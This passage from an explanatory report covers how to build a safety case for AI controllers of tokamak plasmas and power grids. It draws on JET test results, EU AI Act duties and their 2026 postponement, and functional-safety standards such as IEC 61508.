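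JET's operators later returned to 3.0 MA and increased the fuelling. Frigione and colleagues report that a deuterium–tritium plasma then lasted the full five seconds but produced only 2.3 MW of fusion power.

### From test results to a safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions. It makes a claim, gives evidence, explains why the evidence supports the claim, and sets the operating limits within which all this applies. Wang and colleagues did not write one, but a safety case for their ramp-down might look like this:

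| Part | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most one ramp-down in ten disrupts. |
| Argument | The model predicts the plasma well enough, and the plan stays within the stability limits under realistic errors. |
| Evidence | Results on 131 held-out discharges, and predictions that the team recorded before the tests. |
| Operating limits | Starting current up to 140 kA, density and shape within the tested range, all heating beams working, gap errors no larger than in training. |

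Supporting the claim with 95% confidence from tests alone would take 29 ramp-downs without a disruption. The final version of the model has only four such ramp-downs, two at each current, because the team retrained it after the fifth discharge. Earlier results still support the method, but they are weaker evidence for the retrained model and its plans. The loss of beam power in the eighth discharge falls outside the limits in the table, so the case would also need to cover beam failure. A runtime monitor would have to enforce the limits.

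After each successful step, engineers can widen the limits and update the case. They should widen only the limit they have tested. For example, a successful test at a higher current with deuterium would not justify a change of fuel.

### Binding rules

The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in critical infrastructure, including the electricity supply. Providers of these systems must manage risks, meet quality criteria for training and test data, keep technical documentation and monitor the systems after sale. The Act sets no numerical failure rate.

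These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, the date is now 2 August 2028. The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards were late.

The amendment also changed what counts as a safety component. The definition excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A controller that switches power lines to reduce congestion costs could therefore still qualify if a wrong action could cause a dangerous overload.

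Systems on the market before the deadline are exempt until their design changes significantly. An operator who retrains a controller after each step of staged testing would therefore need to know whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

The AI Act's infrastructure category doesn't seem to cover an experimental tokamak, because it supplies no electricity. Aviation law would cover a flow controller on an aircraft, and the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules.

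Older rules for the plant apply whatever software controls it. In the EU, a 2017 regulation on system operation requires transmission operators to meet the N-1 standard. Britain's nuclear site licences require a safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and operating limits derived from that case. Under the Energy Act 2023, fusion plants don't need such a licence.

### Guidance and technical standards

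The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A search in late 2026 found no final version. The draft predates the July amendment, so its examples may change.

According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a system falls into the high-risk infrastructure category only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity and its operator has been officially designated a "critical entity". The same software could therefore be high-risk at one grid company and not at another. Software that detects anomalies in load distribution or grid stability would be high-risk, while software that forecasts demand would not be, as long as other systems handle safety. A learned controller that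 switches lines itself matches neither example.

Functional-safety standards deal with equipment whose failure could hurt people. They are generally voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report, so it describes methods but sets no requirements. It covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI. A more formal series of specifications with the same title is in preparation. Voting on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed in April 2026.

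When a learned controller has had few tests, a conventional safety function is much easier to justify. IEC 61508, the main general standard for functional safety, sets target failure rates. Even its least demanding level requires a safety function that operates continuously to have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Showing this with 95% confidence from operation alone would take about 300,000 hours without such a failure, or 34 years for a single unit.
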